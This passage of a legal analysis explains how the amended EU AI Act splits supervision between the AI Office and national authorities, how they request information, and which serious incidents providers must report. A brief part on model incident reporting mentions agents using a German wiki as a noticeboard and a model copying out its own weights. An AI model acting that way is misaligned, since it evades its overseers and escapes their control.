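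The list does not include public benefits or democratic processes. If a laboratory sells a benefits office a system that assesses claims using the laboratory's own model, the AI Office alone supervises the laboratory. A national authority still supervises the benefits office as a deployer, as it would a police force that bought a tool from a laboratory. This should ease Austria's concern somewhat, because the organisation using the system is likely to hold much of the sensitive data. If the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist it. The Council added that rule in March, after Poland's delegation suggested something similar.

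### Can one body both approve and police a system?

Some high-risk systems need an independent check before sale. The Commission proposed that, for systems the AI Office supervises, it would organise and carry out these checks itself or delegate them to *notified bodies*, the independent testing organisations that member states approve. Spain's delegation warned that this could significantly undermine the Commission's independence as a market surveillance authority. A body that has approved a system may be reluctant to find fault with it later.

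Spain wanted the Commission to meet the same requirements as any notified body and go through the same approval procedure, with experts from the member states taking part. It called this highly desirable but not a red line.

The clause affects few systems, because biometric systems are the only ones on the list of sensitive uses that can need an outside check, and the same-provider rule does not cover regulated products. The Act also already combines the two roles in some cases. As Austria's delegation noted, it makes certain market surveillance authorities act as notified bodies, which they do for biometric systems intended for the police or immigration authorities.

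Spain's objection nevertheless seems to have had some effect. In the March draft, the Council changed "may entrust" to "shall entrust", so that notified bodies must do the testing. This separates testing from enforcement, but the notified bodies act on the Commission's behalf, and the AI Office remains responsible for both the assessments and enforcement. Spain had more success with a smaller request, that the AI Office share the findings of its outside experts and auditors with national authorities. The Council added this in March, and a version is in the final law.

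### Parliament and the final agreement

The Council's ambassadors agreed their position on 13 March 2026. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* described the position as putting "the brakes on the Commission's ambitions". The Commission had proposed to define its own enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, later in an implementing act. The Council added exceptions and wrote the AI Office's main powers into the law itself, although Germany's delegation wondered whether so much detail was necessary. Under the final text, the Commission can use implementing acts only for narrower procedural matters, such as limitation periods and access to the file.

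Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, after the file had gone to its committees on the internal market and on civil liberties (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By then, all the institutions agreed on centralising oversight of same-provider systems, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Estonia's objection to centralisation therefore had little chance in the final negotiations.

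Parliament wanted fewer exceptions than the Council, mainly for regulated products and critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Parliament also preferred the term "group of undertakings" and wanted to explicitly require the AI Office to coordinate with data-protection authorities on matters involving personal data. The final text is closer to the Council's position on all of these points, and Article 75 contains only the general duty to consult. Parliament had more success on resources. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that it had asked for adequate staff, money and technical means for the AI Office. The final law requires adequate resources "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any particular sum.

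The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*), and Parliament approved the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect three days later, less than a week before the duties for hiring tools and other listed high-risk systems would otherwise have begun. The process took about eight months, and the rush to meet that deadline may be one reason some of the exceptions are poorly worded.

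## How do the AI Office and national authorities ask each other for information or action?

Since the Omnibus took effect, the AI Office and national authorities have depended on each other. A national authority that sees a fault in a laboratory's own chatbot has to ask the AI Office to act. An authority investigating the hiring tool may need facts about the model that only the laboratory has. The AI Office may need local officials, or even the police, to get into a company's building.

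Most of the rules for these requests are in Article 75, which the European Commission publishes as amended.

| Request or notice | Legal basis | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| National authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises | Article 75(2a) | Answer within four months |
| National authority passes on a suspicion about such a system | Article 75a(2) | None |
| National authority and AI Office evaluate a general-purpose system together | Article 75(2) | None |
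| National authority asks for information about a model | Article 75(3) | 30 days |
| National authority asks the Commission to use its powers over a model | Article 88(2) | The four-month limit does not apply |
| AI Office asks for help | Article 75(1b) and (1c) | None |
| AI Office announces a planned ban or recall | Article 75(1d) | Before the decision |

### Asking the AI Office to act on a system

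To make a request under Article 75(2a), a national authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect that a provider or deployer has broken the Act. It must name the company, describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain why it suspects a breach, including any harm it knows of. It must send the request through its state's single point of contact.

That last condition could be an obstacle, because an authority in a state without a contact has nobody to send the request through. In spring 2026, the European Commission's list named a contact for only eight of the 27 member states, and three of those designations were not yet final.

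The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request, so it must consider the request seriously but need not agree to it. If an authority sends a request on 1 February 2027, it should know by 1 June whether the AI Office intends to use its powers. Article 75(2a) sets no deadline for the investigation that follows. During that investigation, the AI Office must periodically inform the single point of contact of major developments. Recital 34 of the Omnibus lists the opening of proceedings, a fine and a recall as examples, and leaves the AI Office to judge which other developments are major.

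The Omnibus also created a lighter version of the same request. Under Article 75a(2), an authority that "has reason to suspect" a breach may ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The article does not prescribe what the request must contain or require it to go through the single point of contact, but it also does not oblige the AI Office to answer. It is unclear why the law needs both requests. The lighter one may suit an authority that suspects a breach but cannot yet make a case, or one whose government has not named a single point of contact.

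Article 75(2) of the 2024 Act, whose wording the Omnibus did not change, covers joint evaluation of general-purpose systems that a deployer could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot that an employer could use to rank applicants. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, it must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it, and must inform the AI Board and the other market surveillance authorities. This duty matters mainly for chatbots built on another company's model, because the AI Office alone now supervises laboratories' own chatbots. Article 75(2) does not specify who leads the evaluation or what happens if the two sides disagree. Presumably the national authority makes the final decision about the system, since it is the supervisor.

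### A wrong cross-reference

Article 75(2a) requires the national authority that made a request to assist the AI Office "in accordance with paragraph 1a". But paragraph 1a covers the reporting of serious incidents, and the duty to assist is in paragraph 1b.

This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. In the agreed text of May 2026, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated, the paragraph on assistance was numbered 1a and the one on incidents 1ab. In the published text they are 1b and 1a, but the reference still uses the old number. The mistake should do little harm because paragraph 1b applies to all the authorities involved, whether or not another paragraph refers to it. A company challenging a national authority's help in such a case might still cite the mistake, so a formal correction would be worthwhile.

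### Asking for information about a model

A national authority can use Article 75(3) when it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying general-purpose model. It must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information, and can then send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply without delay, and within 30 days, with the information it considers relevant to whether the system complies.

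Most of this comes from Article 22 of the general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, which governs requests between national authorities. Article 75(3) also applies the procedure in the surrounding chapter "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. In the consolidated text (European Union, 2024), that chapter requires the requesting authority to use a standard electronic form and to send all the information it has that could help. The authority that receives the request must investigate if it does not already have the answer. The requesting authority remains responsible for its case unless the other authority agrees to take it over.

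The chapter also allows an authority to refuse a request for information if the applicant has not shown that it needs the information to establish a breach, or if complying would substantially impair the authority's own work. The AI Office can probably rely on both grounds. Article 75(3) states without qualification that the Office "shall supply" the information, but Article 22 uses the same words and still allows refusals.

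### The hiring tool, day by day

Article 75(3) covers only high-risk systems. Since the Commission's view is that no system counts as high-risk before the tests in Article 6 apply, an authority probably cannot use it for a hiring tool until 2 December 2027. (The same is true of joint evaluations and joint investigations, which also depend on high-risk status.)

Suppose the fifteen-person hiring company is Latvian and launches its tool in mid-December 2027. On Monday 10 January 2028, a rejected applicant complains to the Latvian authority. The authority tests the tool with pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant appears to be a man or a woman, and the tool usually ranks the man higher.

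The authority asks the company for its documentation and the data sets it used to develop the tool. According to the European Commission, Article 74 requires the company to give full access to both. The authority can also see the source code if it needs to and other tests have proved insufficient. By the end of January, it has read everything. The company's instructions to the model never mention sex, and the gap remains when the authority replaces them with a single line asking the model to rank the applicants. The model is therefore the likely cause, and the authority wants to know whether the laboratory ever tested it for this kind of bias.

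The company does not know. It asks the laboratory, relying on their written agreement, and on 14 February it receives a short summary with no figures. The authority then writes directly to the laboratory, which replies on 28 February that it answers to the AI Office. The authority might argue that Article 74 entitles it to the laboratory's data, since those data were also used to develop a high-risk system. This argument seems weak, because Article 75(3) would have little purpose if a national authority could demand such data directly from the laboratory.

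On **Monday 6 March (day 0)**, the authority sends its request to the AI Office. It encloses the results of its own tests and its correspondence with the company and the laboratory, which show that it has tried other ways to get the information. It asks for the laboratory's bias tests, the data behind them and the results. It is a little unclear which language to use, because the general rules assume that both authorities belong to a member state, and the AI Office does not. Unless the two agree otherwise, those rules have the applicant write in its own country's language and the other authority reply in the language of its member state.

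If the AI Office already holds the laboratory's test records, it should send them within days, since 30 days is the outer limit. Otherwise, it has to get them from the laboratory. Article 75(3) does not pause the 30-day period while the laboratory prepares its reply, so if the Office spends a week reading the request and gives the laboratory two weeks to respond, it has about nine days left to check the material and decide what to pass on.

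**Day 30, Wednesday 5 April.** The authority should have its answer. It may still lack what it needs, for several reasons.

The AI Office decides which information is relevant. It might send the average results of the bias tests but leave out the test questions, which the Latvian authority would need to check whether the tests resembled real job applications. The Office may have a good reason, as test questions lose much of their value if they leak and laboratories train on them. But the authority cannot judge the omission, because it does not know what the Office held back. The same discretion makes more sense between two national authorities, because both inspect products and know roughly what the other is looking for. The AI Office supervises models and may not know which details matter in a hiring case.

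The laboratory's tests may also not cover what the authority needs to know. The laboratory might have tested in English when most of the job applications are in Latvian, or tested an earlier version of the model. It may not have tested for bias in hiring at all. The extra evaluation duties for the most powerful models cover systemic risks such as cyberattacks, and a laboratory could do extensive work on those without testing how its model ranks job applicants. Article 75(3) gives access to information but does not require anyone to produce a new test.

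Article 75(3) provides no appeal if the authority finds the answer inadequate, but the authority can send a more precise request. If it did so on 10 April, the new deadline would be 10 May, four months after the original complaint.

In the meantime, the authority can still order the company to correct the bias without proving its cause, because the authority's own tests already show that the tool treats women worse. The missing information matters more for choosing a remedy. A company that does not know whether the bias comes from names, career breaks or something else in the applications may fix only part of it.

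### Asking the Commission to use its powers over the model

The Latvian authority can also ask the Commission, under Article 88(2), to use its enforcement powers over models. This could help if the laboratory's records lack detail, since the Commission could evaluate the model itself. The four-month deadline does not apply, because Article 75(2a) concerns only AI systems that the AI Office supervises. An authority may therefore wait longer for an answer about a model than for one about a single chatbot, even though a faulty model can affect far more products.

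The hiring company can also complain through the AI Office's channel for downstream providers. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the channel covers Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. The company might hesitate to use it because it depends on the laboratory for its only product.

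### What may the authority do with the answer?

The Act's confidentiality rules, in Article 78, apply to everything a market surveillance authority obtains in its work, and Article 75(3) repeats this for information about models. The Latvian authority, for example, would have to be careful about showing the laboratory's test results to the hiring company, even though that company may be the only party that can use them to repair the tool. The authority could probably describe the problem in general terms and order the company to reach a certain result.

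The AI Office must also leave confidential information out of the updates it gives an authority after a request under Article 75(2a). The authority may learn that the Office has fined a laboratory but not see the evidence.

For systems that the AI Office itself supervises, the Omnibus added a rule that information the Office collects under its Article 75a powers may be used only to enforce the AI Act. This could be awkward for authorities that also enforce other laws. Luxembourg, for instance, planned to make its data protection commission the single point of contact. If the AI Office sent that commission findings suggesting that a chatbot misused personal data, the commission would apparently have to gather its own evidence before it could bring a data protection case.

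### What the AI Office can ask for

In the other direction, Article 75(1b) requires national authorities to "cooperate actively" with the AI Office and give it the assistance it needs, including during inspections. They use their ordinary powers for this and follow national procedures where relevant. The AI Office need not meet any particular standard of suspicion before asking. Article 75(1c) contains a separate duty to help with access to a public body's data or AI system.

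In comments that the Council of the EU collected in February 2026, Sweden's delegation warned that requests from the AI Office could be extensive and disrupt an authority's regular work. It asked for an equivalent of Article 23(3) of the general market surveillance law, which lets an authority refuse a request for enforcement measures if complying would substantially impair its own activities.

The final law does not contain such a clause, but how much an authority can refuse depends on what the AI Office wants:

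- If a company obstructs an inspection, the national authority must help, and must call the police where appropriate (Article 75a(4)).
- If the AI Office wants the authority to carry out an investigation or inspection on its behalf, the authority "may" do so (Article 75a(5)).
- If the AI Office wants to borrow the authority's experts or investigators, it needs the authority's agreement (Article 75a(7)).

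Sweden therefore has most of what it wanted for the requests that would take the most time, though the draft it criticised already included the condition for borrowing experts. The Czech delegation was less worried because it thought the draft's provision on territory, apparently the forerunner of Article 75a(5), already prevented too much supervisory work from being transferred to member states.

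The word "may" in Article 75a(5) is in some tension with the general duty to assist. The AI Office could argue that an inspection by local officials is the assistance it needs. But the specific rule probably prevails, since otherwise "may" would mean very little. Recital 33 supports this reading because it forbids the AI Office to use a general power to avoid the limits on a related specific one.

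For the help that remains compulsory, an authority could try to invoke Article 23(3) directly, because the Act extends the general market surveillance law to AI systems. This argument is weak because Article 23 deals with requests between member states, and the legislators wrote a separate duty for requests from the AI Office. As a result, the AI Office can probably cite its own workload when Latvia asks for information about a model, but Latvia cannot do the same when the Office needs help at an obstructed inspection.

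Article 75a also lacks a procedure for reimbursing a national authority that inspects for the AI Office. The authority inspects "for the account of" the Office, which suggests that the Office should pay. The article does let the Office recover its own costs from a company that has broken the rules.

Ireland's delegation raised a different problem with the same provision. It asked how investigating at the AI Office's request would affect authorities that are independent under national law, particularly those with duties under several laws. The final text addresses this concern fairly well, because an authority can decline the request, and if it accepts, its officials act under their own national law. Its independence is less secure when it must support an inspection that the AI Office has chosen and planned.

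Ireland also wanted the AI Office to consult national authorities before opening an investigation, so that they could share what they knew and avoid duplicating work. It asked for "a clear mechanism" but did not really get one. The AI Office must inform the authority in the company's home state before an inspection and send it copies of requests for information, but before opening an investigation the Office has only the general duty to consult "where appropriate".

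### Notice before a ban or recall

Article 75(1d) requires notice to the market surveillance authority for each affected national market before a ban, restriction or recall, so an EU-wide recall of a chatbot would require notifying authorities in all 27 member states. The authorities cannot veto the decision, and the law sets no minimum period between the notice and the decision. Notice given the afternoon before might be lawful, but it would leave an authority little time to object or to warn the hospitals and schools that relied on the system.

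Austria's delegation pointed out that several authorities in one country may supervise the same system. Its example was software that identifies students and monitors them for cheating during exams, which would count as both a biometric system and an education system and would also have transparency duties. Austria asked that the notice go to every authority responsible for the relevant duties. The final text refers to a single authority for each market, so the others will have to learn of the notice from that authority.

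### Joint investigations and the AI Board

Under Article 74(11), market surveillance authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations, which national authorities can carry out among themselves or with the Commission. The AI Office helps coordinate them. The investigation must concern specific categories of high-risk systems "found to present a serious risk" in at least two member states. This condition is demanding because a joint investigation would be most useful for finding out whether a serious risk exists. Nobody has to accept a proposal. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 66 AI Act* shows that the AI Board, likewise, may support joint activities only if the authorities concerned agree.

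The Board's regular forum for this work is a standing subgroup on market surveillance. According to the European Commission's *Article 65*, it also serves as the Act's *administrative cooperation group*, a type of body set up under EU product law to bring together the national inspectors for one kind of product. Such groups develop common test methods, plan joint projects, and compare risk assessments and test results. Their meetings are for market surveillance authorities and the Commission, but the groups can invite companies and consumer groups to discuss particular subjects. According to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 66*, the Commission should support the subgroup's activities.

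The European Commission lists ten meeting dates for the full Board, from September 2024 to November 2026. The documents the Board has endorsed cover codes of practice, technical standards and the AI Act's overlap with medical device law. None concerns a particular investigation, which is unsurprising while most high-risk duties do not yet apply.

Once those duties apply, the subgroup could make up for a weakness in Article 75(3), which is that the AI Office sends its answer only to the authority that asked. If Spanish and Swedish authorities were investigating other hiring tools built on the same model, Article 75(3) would not require the Office to tell them what it had told Latvia. Each would have to try to get the information itself, then send its own request and wait up to 30 days. At a subgroup meeting, the three authorities could at least find out that they were asking about the same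 model.

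## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

The Latvian authority in the example learned about the biased hiring tool from a rejected applicant's complaint. The AI Act also requires companies to report the worst failures of their own systems and models. Who must report, and to whom, depends on what the product is for, who supervises it and how capable the underlying model is. All of these duties use the same term, *serious incident*.

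### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49), which the European Commission reproduces with the Act's other definitions, counts an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
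- the infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The most detailed interpretation of this list is the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which the Commission published in September 2025 for providers of high-risk systems. It is a draft, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

The harm must actually have happened. A provider whose system almost kills someone has nothing to report under this definition. (OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* includes systems that "may cause" such harm, which goes further than the Act.)

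For harm to health, the draft borrows from the EU's medical device rules. It covers life-threatening illness and injury, hospital stays, and temporary impairment of a body function, so a broken wrist would probably count. It also covers psychological illness that prevents someone from functioning day to day, which could matter for chatbots.

Critical infrastructure means the facilities, networks and systems that an essential service, such as the water supply, needs to run. The draft sets a high bar for an "irreversible" disruption. Its examples include damage that forces an operator to rebuild physical infrastructure, records that nobody can restore, and a power substation that would take years to replace. A day-long, citywide power cut that did not damage the grid would probably not qualify, although it would count as a death if someone died as a result.

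The definition covers infringements of fundamental rights whether or not they are serious. The draft would limit reporting to those that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", because authorities might otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, so a hiring tool that usually ranks men above equally qualified women would probably qualify if enough employers used it.

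Guidance probably cannot add a test of scale to a definition that has none. A court might decide that one small firm's rejection of ten women meets the definition. The draft is also not entirely consistent about scale, since its examples of indirect causation include a single person who loses a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable.

Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use it for its purpose. The cost should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price (€1,000 for a €20,000 car), but it is not decisive. Cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods also count. For environmental damage, the draft relies on existing directives, and the criteria are how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible.

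### Directly or indirectly

Under the draft, an AI system's failure causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the failure. The cause is indirect if something else, usually a human decision, comes between the failure and the harm. For example, a doctor may give the wrong treatment after relying on software that misread a scan, or an employer may interview only the applicants whom a hiring tool has approved. The word "indirectly" therefore means that a provider cannot avoid the duty to report by pointing out that a person made the final decision.

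The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected user errors, but it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. This distinction could cause a good deal of argument because some errors are predictable, such as recruiters trusting a ranking more than the instructions advise.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to each other and raised prices without any explicit agreement. The draft's causal test can handle some such cases, because two systems can both be necessary for the same harm. The draft is harder to apply when every system works as designed, because it describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A pricing algorithm that raises prices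 in response to a competitor may not have deviated from anything. Each provider also sees only its own system, so it may not realise there is anything to report.

### Who reports to whom

| Who reports | What triggers the report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system that national authorities supervise | A serious incident that the system caused or probably caused (Article 73) | Market surveillance authority of each state where the incident occurred | Immediately, and within 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
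| Provider of a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises | The same (Article 75(1a)) | AI Office | The same |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident involving the model (Article 55(1)(c)) | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets limits of 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |

Providers of AI systems have to report serious incidents under Article 73 only if the system is classed as high-risk, however severe the harm. A general-purpose chatbot usually isn't, so its provider would usually have no duty under that article to report a suicide that a conversation with the chatbot contributed to. The underlying model's developer must report the death if the model poses systemic risk and its involvement led to the death. If the model doesn't pose systemic risk, nobody has to report the death under the AI Act.

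One event can also require two reports. If the hiring tool is biased, the hiring company might have to report to a national authority and the laboratory to the AI Office. A laboratory that sells a high-risk system built on its own most powerful model might have to report the same incident to the AI Office twice, once for the system and once for the model. The Act does not provide for combining the two reports.

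### How the deadlines work

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was responsible. The deadlines in days are maximums, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

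Article 73(5) lets a provider file an incomplete first report and a complete one later, but sets no deadline for the complete one. This option matters most for critical infrastructure, because a provider may not know after two days whether the damage is irreversible. Under the draft guidance, the provider should still file an initial report.

The two-day limit also applies to a *widespread infringement*, but under the draft guidance only if the infringement is also a serious incident. A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the shared interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the provider is based. It can also be the same unlawful practice by the same company in at least three member states at once.

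Suppose the Latvian hiring company also has customers in Estonia and Lithuania. The tool is the same in all three countries, so any bias is likely to affect applicants in each. The company would then probably have two days to report instead of 15, even if the only complaint so far came from Latvia. The draft's examples of shared interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. Equal treatment in hiring is not among them, but applicants surely share an interest in it.

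The company would have to report to the authorities of all three countries, because Article 73(1) requires a report in each country where the incident occurred. If a provider does not know where it occurred, the draft uses the deployer's place of business instead.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before it informs the authorities, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later search for the cause. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes and overwritten logs as possible alterations. A downstream provider can only partly prevent such changes. The hiring company can leave its own software alone, but the laboratory may update or retire the model the same week, and Article 73 does not prevent this.

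Providers investigate their own incidents, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. National authorities and the AI Office can use their own powers to investigate, but their first account of an incident will usually come from the company with the most to lose from it.

### What deployers have to do

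A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the relevant market surveillance authorities, according to the draft guidance's summary of Article 26(5). Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, it counts as unreachable under the draft, and the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties.

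Private users have no such duties, although they and other affected people can complain.

It is not quite clear whether the provider's deadline can run from the day the deployer learns of an incident. Article 73 counts the days from when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. Suppose an employer notices on 1 March 2028 that the hiring tool is rejecting nearly all women, and tells the hiring company on 2 March. Under the normal 15-day limit, the company has until 17 March if only its own knowledge counts, and until 16 March if the employer's does too. But if the employer says nothing until 20 March, counting the employer's knowledge would make the company late before it had heard of the incident.

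The words "where applicable" probably refer to cases in which the deployer reports instead of the provider. The draft supports this reading, since it counts the days from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

### When another EU law already requires a report

Many organisations that use AI in sensitive fields already report incidents under other laws. Article 73(9) of the AI Act therefore requires providers of systems on the high-risk list to report only infringements of fundamental rights if they are already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules.

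The draft guidance applies this exception to critical infrastructure, for example. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, already requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Banks and other financial firms have similar duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The AI Act's reporting duty still covers cases such as an electricity system that cuts power to poor districts first, or a credit scorer whose use of postcodes excludes minorities.

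The draft seems to exempt more than Article 73(9) does. The article's exemption depends on whether the *provider* is subject to the other law, while the draft exempts whole sectors. A start-up that sells control software to a water company may not itself have to report under NIS2, even though its customer does. Read literally, Article 73 would still require the start-up to report a serious disruption of the water supply, but the draft apparently would not.

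Under the draft's sector-wide reading, the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure would also rarely apply, because the systems most likely to disrupt infrastructure would be exempt from reporting disruptions. But the draft also explains when a disruption already reported under NIS2 should count as a serious incident under the AI Act as well. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and a final version would need to follow one or the other.

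Article 73(10) makes an exception for medical devices. Their makers report deaths and injuries under medical device law. Under the AI Act, they report only infringements of fundamental rights, to an authority that each state chooses. Makers of toys and lifts may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and their own product laws. Under the draft, Article 73 does not apply to systems in products covered by Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. The draft lists machinery with toys and lifts, but the Omnibus has since moved machinery to Section B.

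The Commission promised to explain later how reports under the AI Act relate to some other notifications, including those for personal data breaches. The same failure can easily be both a reportable AI incident and a data breach. If an AI agent sends personnel files to the wrong people, for instance, the employer may have to notify a data protection authority whatever the AI Act requires.

### Portugal's question

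The Omnibus created a separate rule for high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises. In the February 2026 draft, the rule was a single sentence requiring providers of these systems to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In comments that the Council of the EU collected, Portugal's delegation asked how this would be coordinated with national authorities, particularly where an incident occurred in one member state or required action there. It also asked who would handle investigations and corrective measures, and whether national authorities would keep any complementary role.

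Article 75(1a), in the final text published by the European Commission, requires the AI Office to "promptly transmit the relevant information" to the market surveillance authority of the state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. Paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 apply with the necessary changes, so the deadlines are the same, and the AI Office takes over the duty to respond to a report within seven days.

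The text is also fairly clear that the AI Office follows up by investigating the provider and ordering any correction, because it has exclusive power over the provider. National authorities can assist it, ask it to act, and supervise deployers outside the provider's undertaking.

The national authority that receives information about an incident may not be in the country where the incident happened. Suppose an American laboratory with a legal representative in Dublin sells a system that runs on its own model and ranks emergency calls by urgency. This use is on the high-risk list. An ambulance service in Porto uses the system, and in January 2028 it gives a heart attack a low priority and the caller dies. The laboratory must report to the AI Office within ten days of becoming aware of the incident, and the AI Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in Ireland. Article 75(1a)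 does not require anyone to inform the authority in Portugal.

If the laboratory had instead built the system on a model from a company outside its own undertaking, it would have had to report directly to Portugal under Article 73.

The Irish authority cannot do much with the information, since it has no power over the laboratory's system and nobody died in Ireland. The Portuguese authority supervises the ambulance service and could check whether other dispatchers there rely on the same software. The drafters may have borrowed the rule from a neighbouring paragraph of the February draft, under which copies of the Commission's information requests went to the state where the company or its representative was located. Informing that state makes sense when the company is being investigated, but much less sense when an incident has happened elsewhere.

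Portugal could also find out from the ambulance service. As deployer, the service must inform the relevant market surveillance authorities, presumably including Portugal's, if it identifies a serious incident. This works only if the service realises that the software was at fault. The laboratory may be better placed to notice, particularly if it has seen the same error elsewhere.

The AI Office also has a general duty to consult national authorities "where appropriate", and Article 75(1a) does not forbid it from informing Portugal voluntarily. When a report concerns an infringement of fundamental rights, Article 73(7) requires the authority that receives it to inform the national bodies that protect those rights. If that authority is the AI Office, this should mean the bodies in the country where the infringement occurred, though the text does not specify a country. There is no such rule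 for deaths. The simplest solution would be for the AI Office to send every report to the states where the harm happened as well as to the provider's home state.

Article 75(1a) is also odd in not applying the exception for medical devices in Article 73(10). This does not affect a laboratory's own devices, which stay with national authorities. But the AI Office probably supervises high-risk symptom checkers inside very large search engines, and their providers would apparently have to report deaths and injuries to it as well as under medical device law.

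### Reports about models

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures", but it does not set a deadline in days. Providers can find deadlines in the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

Companies that sign this chapter agree to submit a first report within these limits:

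- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even if the model itself copies them out;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

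A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement, which may be long after it learned of the harm. If a company read about a hospital's computer failure in the news in March but discovered only in June that an attacker had used its model, its five days would start in June. To shorten such delays, the Code requires companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for downstream providers and users to report incidents, for example by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

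The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can leave a full analysis of the cause until later. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm, if possible, and assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. The company makes much of that judgement itself, so the final report could take a long time.

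The Code has no shorter deadline for widespread infringements. If the model behind the hiring tool discriminates against women across the EU, the laboratory has 15 days to report, while the fifteen-person company that uses the model probably has two days. Giving the laboratory the shorter deadline would arguably make more sense, because it has more staff and its model may be causing the same harm in many other products.

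The cybersecurity category also fits the law a little awkwardly, because Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The article defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and the draft guidance refers readers to the Commission's guidelines on model providers, which explain how the Commission applies the term to models. A breach that disables a hospital or exposes personal data may still fit one of the listed harms. The theft of a model's weights is harder to fit, at least until someone uses the stolen model to do damage.

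Incidents in 2026 have already tested these limits. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reported that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI about agents that used a German wiki as a noticeboard. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, and the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require one. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's breach of the AI company Hugging Face had to be reported, but that similar incidents in the future may not have to be.

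Companies that have not signed the Code must still report without undue delay. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they have to explain to the AI Office how they intend to comply with the Act. The Commission could presumably use the Code's deadlines to judge what counts as undue delay, but these companies could argue that a different period was reasonable.

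It is also unclear when a laboratory should report to national authorities. Article 55(1)(c) requires this "as appropriate" and the Code "as applicable", but neither defines its phrase. A sensible interpretation would include at least the authority that supervises the product in which the harm occurred. However, a laboratory that sees only the text sent by a customer's software may not know which product was involved or which authority supervises it.

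### The guidance and the templates

Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports about high-risk systems by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September, with a proposed reporting template, and accepted comments until 7 November. No final version appears to exist. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

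The draft is unfinished. Several of its lists end in empty placeholders, and a passage on when providers should communicate with notified bodies breaks off without answering. Parts of it are also out of date because of the Omnibus. The draft has providers report only to national authorities and omits the separate rule for systems that the AI Office supervises. Some countries are not waiting for the final version. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* reports that Spain's AI authority has published its own guide to reporting serious incidents. National guides help companies, but they could lead to different thresholds in different countries if the Commission takes much longer to finish the draft.

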